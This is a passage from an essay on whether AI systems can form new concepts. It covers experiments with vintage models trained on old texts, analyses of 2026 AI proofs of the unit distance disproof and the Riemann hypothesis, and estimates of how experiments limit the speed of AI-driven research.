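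The experiment used five pairs of rival explanations, three from history and two that the researchers constructed. The historical pairs were Einstein against Lorentz, dark energy against grey dust as the reason distant supernovae look faint, and quasicrystals against Linus Pauling's view that ordinary crystals had grown together in a misleading pattern. The researchers gave the model each pair 12 times with the real names and 12 times with every name replaced. In a third version, they also removed the figures showing how well each explanation fitted the data.

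| Pair | Named | Disguised | Disguised, without the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Einstein or Lorentz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Guessing would give 50%. The paper concludes that on these five episodes the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer rather than judging the explanations. Relativity was still recognisable when disguised because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) can be identified whatever its symbols are called.

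The results for individual pairs make this conclusion less certain. Nobody had written a history of the constructed pairs, so the model had nothing to recall, yet it got 83% of them right when the names were left in. Perhaps it reasoned from the meaning of ordinary words, which the disguise removed along with the history. The model was right in 48% of disguised trials overall, but in only 17 of 48, or 35%, when relativity is left out, which suggests that it may have leaned towards the wrong explanation rather than guessed.

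The model was small and open, with 20 billion parameters, and five episodes are very few, even when repeated. Stronger models handled the made-up vocabulary in Shi and colleagues' puzzles well, so they might do better here too. The task was also much easier than discovery, because the model only had to choose between explanations that someone else had written.

### Why failure and success both count for little

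The vintage models do poorly on grade-school science, so it is not surprising that GPT-1900 did not discover relativity. Luo and colleagues gave them the harder part of a multiple-choice test, on which guessing scores about 25%. GPT-1900 scored 23.9%, TypewriterLM 27.9% and Talkie 35.6%, while a modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 51.6%.

Vintage models score lower partly because the tests use modern English. Luo and colleagues took a test of common sense, kept the questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite some of them in older prose. Talkie's score changed little, from 51.2% to 52.3%, but a small modern model's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. So Talkie understands everyday situations about as well as a small modern model when the questions are in older prose. It is still far less capable than the systems that proved open problems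 in 2026.

Poor text also holds these models back. The software that transcribes scanned pages makes many mistakes with old print. The Decoder reports that in the Talkie team's experiments, a model trained on standard machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cutoff. Even the text used to train Talkie's modern twin is cleaner and covers different subjects.

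If a model this small fails to reach the new concept, that is only weak evidence that the abstraction barrier is real. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the barrier is as likely to be real as not, and the model has a 1% chance of reaching the concept if there is no barrier and no chance if there is one. A failure then raises the probability of the barrier from 50% to about 50.3%.

A success would be stronger evidence than a failure, but the possibility of leaked text or hints in the prompt would weaken it. Suppose these produce a false success 2% of the time, whether or not the barrier is real. A success would then lower the probability of the barrier only to about 40%, whereas without leaks or hints it would prove that the barrier does not exist. Cleaner data would therefore make a success convincing, but a failure would be informative only if the models were more capable.

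More capable vintage models may become available. In April, Levine and colleagues were training one comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That model would be a large improvement on Talkie but still about four years behind the best current models. A further increase would need much more old text, and the supply is limited.

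### What a fair test would need

Before attempting a discovery, a vintage model should show that it can do the ordinary science of its time, for example by passing a university physics examination from just after its cutoff date. If it can't solve problems that hundreds of students solved that year, we can't conclude anything about concepts from its failure to find general relativity.

General relativity is also a poor first test, because almost any physicist of 1911 would have failed it. Discoveries that several people made independently are better, because they were clearly within reach of people at the time. For example, in 1936 Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Emil Post each gave a precise definition of what a person or machine can calculate by following rules, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent. Levine and colleagues list Turing's paper among the later ideas that researchers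 could look for in a model with Talkie's cutoff. This discovery is a good test for a text-only model because it needed no laboratory, and mathematicians can prove whether the model's definition is equivalent to the old ones.

Physics also offers some targets of this kind. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examines eight episodes in particle physics and finds that in four of them theorists introduced a concept to make a theory consistent, before any experiment had revealed it. One was the charm quark, which they needed to cancel out certain unwanted processes. A test based on the charm quark would need a cutoff in the 1960s, which would provide far more text but also raise copyright problems. Later cutoffs are technically possible. Luo and colleagues mention models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, though the largest has only 4 billion parameters.

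The organisers would have to search the training text for the particular discovery, in addition to measuring leakage in general, because surprise alone can't show whether the answer leaked. A vintage model may find the true theory less surprising than its false rivals because its training text described the theory, or because it correctly judged the theory more plausible, which is what the test is meant to detect.

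Scoring also needs care, because a judge who knows about light quanta can easily read them into a vague sentence about pulses. The organisers could mix the model's answers with real speculations from the period and have physicists mark them all, without knowing which is which, against criteria fixed in advance. They should also publish every attempt, because one good answer in a thousand is much weaker evidence than one in three. To test whether the prompts give the answer away, they could write a second set with hints that point equally strongly to a false theory. If the model adopts the false theory just as readily, it is following the hints.

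Finally, a test needs many targets of varying difficulty. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and Gao, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 17,000 cases from eight scientific fields. In each case, a model is given the papers that a later paper built on and tries to predict the later paper's main insight. The benchmark doesn't depend on how one genius made a discovery, but someone has already chosen the right papers to combine, and a current model may have been trained on the later paper. Giving similar cases to models trained only on texts published before the later papers would remove the second problem.

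With enough cases, researchers could separate the discoveries that recombined existing ideas from those that needed a new basic concept, then compare increasingly large models trained on old texts. If larger models steadily recovered more of the recombinations but none of the discoveries that needed new concepts, even those that several people had made independently, that would be much better evidence for an abstraction barrier than these experiments have produced.

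## Whether AI's mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 contain new concepts

Vintage models are too weak to show what the best current systems can do. In 2026 those systems proved theorems that human mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This is the strongest evidence that training on human data doesn't keep AI near human level, at least in mathematics. The systems may not have formed new concepts, since a new proof can consist entirely of old ideas. But a proof sets out its steps, so mathematicians can try to trace where each idea came from. They have done this most thoroughly for a problem in plane geometry.

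### Pairs of points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n* pairs. Erdős got more pairs by using longer distances between grid points. Some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways, such as 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². With both orders and all signs, this gives each point away from the edge 16 neighbours at distance √65. Shrinking the grid so that √65 becomes one unit then gives about 8*n* pairs.

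Using 1,105 instead of 65 gives 32 neighbours, but larger numbers need larger grids, and the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* was large enough.

An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, with no human help beyond the statement of the problem. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof, followed by a comment from each of its nine authors.

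Erdős's grid consists of the complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Dividing such a number by its mirror image, *a* − *bi*, gives a step of length one. For example, (2 + *i*)/(2 − *i*) = (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has length one because 3² + 4² = 5². This step comes from the prime 5, which factors into the mirror-image pair (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Erdős got more steps by using more primes of this kind within the same number system.

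OpenAI's model instead kept a fixed set of primes and used ever larger number systems. Erdős's system has degree 2 because each number in it combines two basic numbers, 1 and *i*. In a system of degree 2*f*, each number combines 2*f* basic numbers, and a suitable prime such as 101 splits into *f* mirror-image pairs of factors instead of one pair. Each extra pair multiplies the number of possible steps.

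The numbers in such a system form a lattice in 2*f* dimensions. To get points in the plane, the proof takes the lattice points in a bounded region and keeps only two coordinates of each. The model chose number systems in which a step that has length one in these two coordinates also has length one in every other pair of coordinates. The proof can therefore count these steps in the full lattice and use that count for the plane.

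The gain comes from exponential growth. In an invented example, raising *f* by one multiplies the number of points, *n*, by 1,000 and the number of unit neighbours of a typical point by 2. Then *n* = 1000^*f*, and each point has 2^*f* neighbours, or about *n*^0.1. The number of pairs is roughly *n*^1.1, which is more than Erdős's conjecture allows.

The actual gain is much smaller. Alon and colleagues' explicit example has an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014114. Even for 10¹⁰⁰ points, the extra factor *n*^0.014114 is only about 26. The best upper bound, from 1984, has an exponent of 4/3, so most of the original problem is still open.

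### Where the ideas came from

Larger number systems normally bring complications that cancel the gain. Their numbers are spread more thinly, and factorisation into primes can become ambiguous in more ways. In 1964, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed that these complications stay mild in some infinite towers of number systems. Alon and colleagues also trace the method for finding many unit steps to work by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and the control over how primes split to work by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Other mathematicians had already used such towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres.

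The model's main addition was to let the degree of the number system grow without limit in a problem about the plane. Codes and sphere packings already involve many dimensions, so high-dimensional lattices are a natural choice there. In the plane, the obvious generalisation is to pick one larger number system and use more primes. Sawin explains that this gives Erdős's bound again for any choice of system, so the calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using many number systems of limited degree. He had also thought of raising the degree, but found it daunting, and in his experience it often fails.

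Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the AI's solution would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one and they had spent about as long on it. Nobody had a reason to assemble them, since most specialists believed the conjecture. Her claim cannot be checked, and Tsimerman warns that finished proofs always look more obvious than they were. But if she is right, the experts already had all the concepts they needed to find it.

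Arul Shankar thinks the model changed the usual approach to the problem by fixing the primes and varying the number system, and that current models can have original, ingenious ideas. Sendhil Mullainathan, senior author on the orbit study, thinks the disproof introduced small new abstractions but drew on ideas already in the literature.

The model dropped the unstated rule that the number system stays small while the set of points grows. In Boden's terms, one could call this a transformation, but a modest one, because number systems of growing degree were already familiar in other parts of mathematics. The model didn't introduce a new basic concept, and every object in its argument already had a name. The complete argument fits in a few pages for a reader who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory.

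### How long a hint the experts needed

Timothy Gowers proposes a way to measure how far a proof lies from what experts already know. It uses the shortest string of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the string has *k* bits and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, since an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* strings. Ten bits of hints would mean about a thousand strings to try, and forty bits about a trillion.

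Common moves get short codes. "Look for a counterexample" might need only one bit, because the alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more, so if experts gave the conjecture a 1 in 16 chance of being false, the hint to disprove it would count as four bits. For the unit distance problem, a further hint would be to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks the whole string would be fairly short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related distance problem would have needed a much longer one, because it used several surprising ideas.

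The length of the hint an expert would need to find a proof is more useful for this debate than whether the proof is impressive. A concept that no expert has can't have a short code, so the hint would have to explain it in full. By this measure, the unit distance disproof looks like a long search among known ideas, with one unusual choice along the way. However, the length depends on who designs the code for the hint, and nobody has calculated it for a real proof.

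It also explains why the model had an advantage. Shankar reports that in its written reasoning, the model went through a great many ideas, mostly aimed at a counterexample, and then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. A system that knows most of the literature and can spend time on unpromising ideas can try many approaches. Gowers was relieved that the result was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample through persistence and luck. But he expected AI to solve many problems that would be harder to explain that way, and within six months it had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

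### How the proof of the Riemann hypothesis works

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes below any large number *x* stays close to a standard estimate. There are 5,761,455 primes below 100 million, and the estimate is too high by only 754. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than √*x*, which is 10,000 in this example.

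The formal statement is about the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes. Some of its zeros are easy to find, and the hypothesis is that all the others lie on the line where the real part is ½. A zero off that line would produce larger errors. If its real part were 0.6, for example, the errors would repeatedly reach a size of roughly *x*^0.6.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and its generalisation to a family of related functions, with the company's AI, Claude. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, and two independent checking programs accepted the proof (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

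Naskręcki (2026) outlines the argument in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The one hard part is showing that, over certain long stretches of numbers, a weighted count of primes exceeds its expected value by at most about √*x*. The rest is fairly standard analysis. A zero to the right of the critical line would push the count above this limit somewhere in those stretches, so no such zero can exist. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left.

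The limit on the count comes from a descendant of the method Sergei Stepanov used around 1969 to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. The method relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting each zero as many times as it repeats. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a tenfold zero at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most 100 solutions, instead of the 1,000 that single zeros would allow.

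Mathematicians can show that a polynomial has a repeated zero by differentiating it, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. According to Alpöge's announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the proof replaces repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift in the chain imitates one more repetition. Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts to count primes up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

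Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method. He then combined two ideas in a simpler setting and worked out which situation in number theory resembled it. After that, by his account, Claude far outpaced him. So Alpöge chose the problem and the analogy, and Claude produced the most surprising step.

Both this proof and the unit distance disproof depend mainly on making a familiar object grow with the problem. Theta lifts and towers of number systems were already known. But using a long chain of lifts as a substitute for repeated zeros may be a new idea in a stronger sense, because it gives an old operation a new role. Einstein's reading of "local time" also began with something that already had a symbol. If other proofs come to rely on such chains, mathematicians will probably name the technique and treat it as a concept.

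In March, Terence Tao had said that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. What is clear about the proof so far fits a new connection better. But Williams says the proof is too long, broad and rough to tell whether it contains the new ideas mathematicians hoped for. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," as McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes*.

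### What a shorter proof can reveal

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that the compact edition also passed all his checks. That edition is less than 1/200 the length of the original proof, so nearly all of the original's length was unnecessary.

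The number of lines in a formal proof depends on many things besides the concepts it uses. *Beyond the Library* (2026), a paper on translating research mathematics into Lean, compares two formal versions of the unit distance disproof. Its own version has 14,831 lines and another system's has more than twice as many, though both assume the same two older results without proof. A proof can also be very long without containing any new idea. Dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, proving 30,300 intermediate theorems on the way, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Human mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, and Buzzard, who has a grant to formalise it, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

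| Formal proof | Lines of Lean | Origin of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, version in *Beyond the Library* | 14,831 | OpenAI's model |
| Unit distance, other version | About 33,000 | OpenAI's model |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | Human mathematicians |
| Riemann hypothesis, original | 17 million | Alpöge and Claude |
| Riemann hypothesis, readable edition | About 300,000 | Rewriting of the original |
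| Riemann hypothesis, compact edition | About 76,000 | Rewriting of the original |

You can shorten a Lean proof without a new concept by deleting steps that nothing else uses, proving a repeated argument once and citing it, or calling a search procedure that fills in routine steps. The two editions of the shorter proof also differ in length by a factor of four, and the shorter edition is harder to read. A rewriter who cares only about length might remove a helpful definition because writing it out in full takes fewer lines.

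Shortening a proof is more informative if one looks at which definitions make it possible. Lean requires a definition for every object a proof mentions, so the shorter version may contain definitions that are new to Lean even if mathematicians already had the concepts. A definition that saves far more lines than it takes passes Cao and Yang's compression test, but a researcher would still have to search the literature to find out whether the idea was already known. The checks on the Riemann proof didn't address this, because they were meant to confirm that the stated theorems follow from Lean's axioms.

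A count of new definitions can also miss important ideas. The decision to use √*X* theta lifts, for example, may appear in Lean as one short expression inside a definition. A better test is to change that expression, for instance by using a chain of fixed length, and see whether the proof still works. If the proof then fails and no other known method can repair it, the choice of length is part of what the proof added.

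Human-readable accounts are still incomplete where a new concept would most likely be. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the limit on the prime count to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the theorem but also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. Both works explain clearly why the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis, but offer much less explanation of why the bound is true.

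McBurnett reports that within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom had extended the method to a further version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. This suggests that the proof contains a general technique and not just a huge collection of special cases. But the new results are closely related to the old one, and Alpöge had predicted an extension of this kind. Using the method in a distant area would be better evidence of a new concept.

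### Thirty-two problems in six months

Individual cases might be unrepresentative, so it helps to look at how many problems AI has helped to solve. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four.

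AI systems are not specialising in counterexamples, which Gowers thought a system might find without deep insight, though one could still suspect this earlier in the year. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

But a proof can recombine known ideas just as a counterexample can, so these proportions are weak evidence about whether the results contain new concepts. The ranking also favours problems with familiar names and many people working near them, because papers mention those often, and such problems aren't necessarily deep. One method can settle several related problems, as Alpöge's did with the original and generalised Riemann hypotheses, so 32 solutions may contain fewer than 32 ideas. The wave also includes results that people found with heavy AI assistance, and a count can't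 show which ideas came from the people and which from the AI.

A list of open problems contains only problems that somebody has already stated, so it leaves out useful theories that nobody has thought of yet. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate of solving listed problems a crude metric. It also notes that the number of mathematics papers has doubled in some areas in less than a year, but that the value of AI's contributions is hard to judge.

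Some of the breakthroughs may have come from giving problems more attention rather than from new ideas. In his comment on the unit distance problem, Daniel Litt contrasts mathematicians, who pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, with AI systems, which work through whole lists and solve some fraction. If many famous problems had survived because too few people with the right combination of knowledge had tried them, a persistent system would solve a lot of them quickly. Litt had thought such problems were rare, but suspected that mathematicians were about to discover many more. The solved problems would then have been easier than their reputations suggested, though this is hard to believe of the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of the best number theorists tried to prove.

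### Whether a proof has to give insight

The Riemann proof is correct, but mathematicians disagree about what it has achieved. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. Mathematicians' ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and the usual explanation of why they are still convincing is that someone could in principle turn them into complete formal proofs. This makes the formal proof the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians should reconsider that ideal now that AI generates so many formal proofs, because they can have a perfect formal proof without understanding anything.

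They also point out that a reader can check an ordinary proof personally. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines. However, anyone with enough computing power can run the checkers, and several mathematicians did so independently. They have to trust the software, but that is a much weaker kind of trust than believing a colleague who says a long argument works. There is little left to dispute about whether the theorem is true.

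Their case is stronger on insight. But readers will understand the Riemann proof gradually, as the guides improve and more people study them. If insight were part of the definition of proof, the theorem would also become proved gradually, which is an odd result. It is clearer to say that Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026 and that people don't yet understand it well. As with Lerchner's use of "concept", the choice of word doesn't change what a machine has produced.

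Whether people understand a proof also doesn't settle whether it contains new concepts. Experts understand the unit distance disproof completely and can name a source for nearly all of its ideas. The Riemann proof might contain a new concept that no person has yet understood, so the lack of human insight doesn't show that it is a mere calculation. A clear explanation of the proof wouldn't show that it contains anything new, either.

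Tao's concern is more practical. He argued, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, that mathematicians should care less about who proves a result first and more about what happens to it afterwards. In his view, the most valuable stage is when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Results have been reworked this way many times before. For example, Newton wrote the *Principia* largely in the language of geometry, and Leonhard Euler and others later recast mechanics in terms of calculus, which made the same physics far easier to use.

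New concepts often appear at this later stage, when someone looks for the definition that makes a difficult argument seem natural. Alpöge seems to agree. According to McBurnett, he thinks the real lesson of the proof is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign of a poor set-up. If he is right, this famous theorem was proved without the concepts that would best explain it.

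AI systems are helping with this stage too. Claude worked on the shorter version, and several systems drafted the guides. Tao calls AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. Choosing a good definition also requires a sense of which parts of an argument matter, so a system that can't identify those parts in a finished proof will struggle to build a concept around them.

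### Three explanations and what they imply

The breakthroughs could be old ideas pushed further than people had pushed them. The unit distance disproof fits this description well. If most of the other results are similar, the abstraction barrier could be real in that models depend on human concepts, but it would not keep their mathematical ability near human level. The prediction that a single system levels off near human level has already failed in mathematics. A defender of the barrier could still argue that models will run out of useful ways to recombine human ideas, but nobody knows how many are left.

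Some of the proofs could contain new ideas that mathematicians haven't yet recognised. Mathematicians have overlooked new ideas before. Joseph Liouville, for example, published Galois's main work only in 1846, fourteen years after Galois died. The best candidate for a new concept so far is the long chain of theta lifts. If it is one, that would count directly against the barrier, because Claude would have gone beyond the concepts in the human mathematics it learned from. The result would apply first to areas with a reliable verifier, such as mathematics and games.

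Surprise is poor evidence that a proof contains a new concept, because a step can also be unexpected when people had wrongly dismissed an old concept. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's Move 37. But Move 37 was an ordinary legal move that people could have considered at any time.

A proof could also contain no compact idea. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations in their 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map. Later mathematicians reduced the number to 633, but nobody has found a short explanation that avoids checking cases. If many AI proofs are like this, the systems are surpassing people by checking and keeping track of many cases. That would leave open whether they can form new concepts, and their skill with cases might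 not carry over to sciences where checking each one requires an experiment.

The Riemann proof is probably not case-by-case throughout, because such an argument would be unlikely to shrink more than 200-fold in five days, or to extend to new families of number systems within ten. But the hard estimate could have a large part that no definition simplifies. Failing to find a short explanation would not settle whether it does, because in general there is no way to be sure that a shorter proof doesn't exist.

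The explanations can all be true of different parts of one proof. A reader might find a familiar method, a new way of using it, and thousands of lines that only handle exceptions. So the useful evidence will come from studying the steps of particular proofs rather than from a list of solved problems.

### Problems that nobody has posed

Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and Erdős stated his conjecture in 1946. In both cases the AI system received a precise target in terms that people had chosen, and a proof checker or a group of experts could check whether it had succeeded. Building a theory is different, as when Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry around new definitions. A proof checker could have confirmed his theorems, but because of the verifier gap it could not have confirmed that the definitions were worth having.

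OpenAI's Noam Brown made a similar distinction in August, after an earlier series of results. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him as saying that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics". The Riemann proof came later, but it doesn't obviously change his point, since it answers an old question. Litt writes that many people in his field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, work on long research programmes rather than separate problems. In May he thought AI had made minimal impact there so far, though he didn't expect this to last.

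Gowers guesses that AI will soon also reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. He gives no detailed argument for this, but these skills overlap with proving theorems. A mathematician trying to prove a hard theorem often has to invent intermediate statements, and a good one can become more important than the theorem. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem had to state thousands of intermediate results, although they had a human proof to guide them.

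The large number of AI proofs may also make theory-building easier to automate. A program could search thousands of formal proofs for definitions that would shorten many of them, as Stitch does on a small scale with computer programs. This would select definitions that are useful across mathematics, not just for one problem. But it would still favour concepts that help with questions people have already asked, and mathematicians would have to work with the new definitions for some time to learn whether they also help with new questions.

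## Whether superintelligence needs new concepts, and how much the need would slow it

AI systems might continue to prove theorems without ever learning to build theories. They could perhaps still become superintelligent by Genewein and colleagues' standard, which requires outperforming tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Thirty thousand experts would put in 300,000 person-years of work over the ten years. To match that in one year, a developer could run 300,000 copies of a human-level system at human speed, or 3,000 copies at 100 times human speed, as long as the work divides up well among the copies.

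For comparison, Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 working years for one person. The expert group would put in nearly 700 times as much work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold each year, because a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, developers spend 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms need only a third as much computation for the same result. At that rate, effective computing power would grow about 1,000-fold in three years, which is more than the 700-fold difference.

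### Whether numbers and speed are enough

Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would fall short of superintelligence. Such a workforce would also have advantages that no human organisation has. A new copy starts with everything the original has learned, without the years of training a new employee needs. Copies can also exchange information much faster than people, so one system could direct a huge organisation without many layers of management.

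But human organisations also invent concepts. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a definition of the capacity of a communication channel. Engineers had generally assumed that sending a message over a noisy line with fewer and fewer errors meant sending it more and more slowly. Shannon proved that one can make errors as rare as one likes at any speed below

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

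where *B* is the range of frequencies the line carries and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. For a telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise, the limit is about 30,000 bits per second. A thousand extra engineers without this concept could have built better lines, but they wouldn't have known how much room for improvement was left. An AI workforce that could only use existing concepts would lose to Bell Labs on a problem like this.

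An AI limited to existing human concepts would lose to the experts in the definition less often than one might expect, because those experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. An AI trained today already has every concept that people have published since then. If a problem requires an idea first published in 2015, the experts have to come up with it themselves, while the AI has read about it. The AI needs a new concept only where the experts would find one that the rest of the world has not found since 2010.

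Whether more copies of a system could produce such a concept depends on why one copy can't. If computation by itself cannot discover concepts, as Lerchner's argument implies on its strongest reading, adding copies won't help. But if a single system fails because it forgets what it tried or gives up too early on ideas that seem unpromising, a large group with a shared memory might succeed, as generations of biologists did in working out the modern concept of a gene.

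Human groups get part of their strength from differences between their members, and copies of one model have few. In *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), an essay on AI-driven science, the computer scientist Emmanuel Jeannot warns that when the agents that propose, test and check hypotheses all share one underlying model, they also share its blind spots. A standard formula in statistics shows how much this can matter. If *n* estimates have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them is only as good as averaging

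*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a million copies and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten. This is less of a problem for a search, where the copies can try different things and one success is enough. It is more serious when the group has to judge which strange idea deserves another ten years of work, because the copies will tend to dismiss the same ones. Genewein and colleagues list it as an open question how much a group of near-identical models can gain from working together.

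### What patents and papers can show

If most past progress came from recombining existing ideas, an AI that could only recombine them might still make a lot of progress. Hyejin Youn, Deborah Strumsky and colleagues examined this for technology in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2015), using United States patents from 1790 to 2010. The patent office labels each invention with codes for the technologies it uses. Youn and colleagues treated a code's first appearance as a new technology, and the first appearance of a set of codes together as a new combination. New technologies became much rarer over time, but new combinations continued to make up about 60% of patents. Most of the rest reused existing combinations.

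In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi, Satyam Mukherjee and colleagues examined which journals were cited together in 17.9 million papers. They compared how often each pair of journals occurred with how often it would occur if the citations were shuffled. Papers that cited mostly conventional pairs, plus a few very unusual ones, were the most likely to be highly cited. About 9 in 100 of them were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, nearly twice the usual rate.

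Both studies support the view that recombination accounts for most inventions and many influential papers. But counting combinations is bound to make new building blocks look unimportant. Adding one technology to an existing 1,000 makes 1,000 new pairs possible. If inventors patent them all, the records will contain one new technology and 1,000 new combinations, even though all of those combinations depend on the new technology.

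The most basic concepts may not appear in these records. Nobody can patent a law of nature, so "electron" would show up only through the devices people later built with it. The patent office also revises its codes as technologies become established and relabels old patents to match, so the count for recent decades may be too low. A method based on citations can't detect novelty in a paper with no reference list, such as Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity.

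So the studies suggest that an AI limited to existing concepts could do most of what people now call innovation, and do it for years. They don't show how long it would take to run out of useful combinations if nobody added new concepts. The patent record is mildly encouraging, since inventors kept finding new combinations at the same rate for more than a century even as new patent codes appeared more slowly.

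### Experiments that computing cannot hurry

If superintelligence does need new concepts and AI systems can form them, the embodied bottleneck would still slow their progress on concepts about the physical world, because faster computers don't speed up experiments. Genewein and colleagues add that moving and assembling matter takes time, and that nobody can simulate an unfamiliar organism precisely enough over long periods to avoid waiting for experiments.

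The length of the wait depends partly on which data already exist. When Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, he could check it at once against Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had measured the orbit's anomaly decades earlier. To check whether the Sun bends starlight, astronomers needed a total eclipse, which no amount of thinking could bring forward. Rain spoiled an attempt in 1912 and the outbreak of war spoiled another in 1914, so the first convincing photographs date from 1919.

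A rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for parallel computers shows what such waits do to the overall pace. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Take a ten-year research project with eight years of thinking and two years of experiments. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, it takes about a month instead of eight years, but the experiments still take two years. The project speeds up 4.8 times, and even infinitely fast thinking would only make it 5 times.

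| Share of research time that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50.3 times | 100 times |

How much faster research becomes depends far more on the share of research time spent thinking than on the speed of thought. If thinking takes 80% of the time, making it 100 times faster makes research 4.8 times faster, and making it a million times faster raises that only to 5. If thinking takes 99% of the time, making it 100 times faster makes research about 50 times faster. Nobody has good figures for these shares, and they must vary enormously between fields such as number theory and the biology of ageing.

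### Fewer, cheaper and parallel experiments

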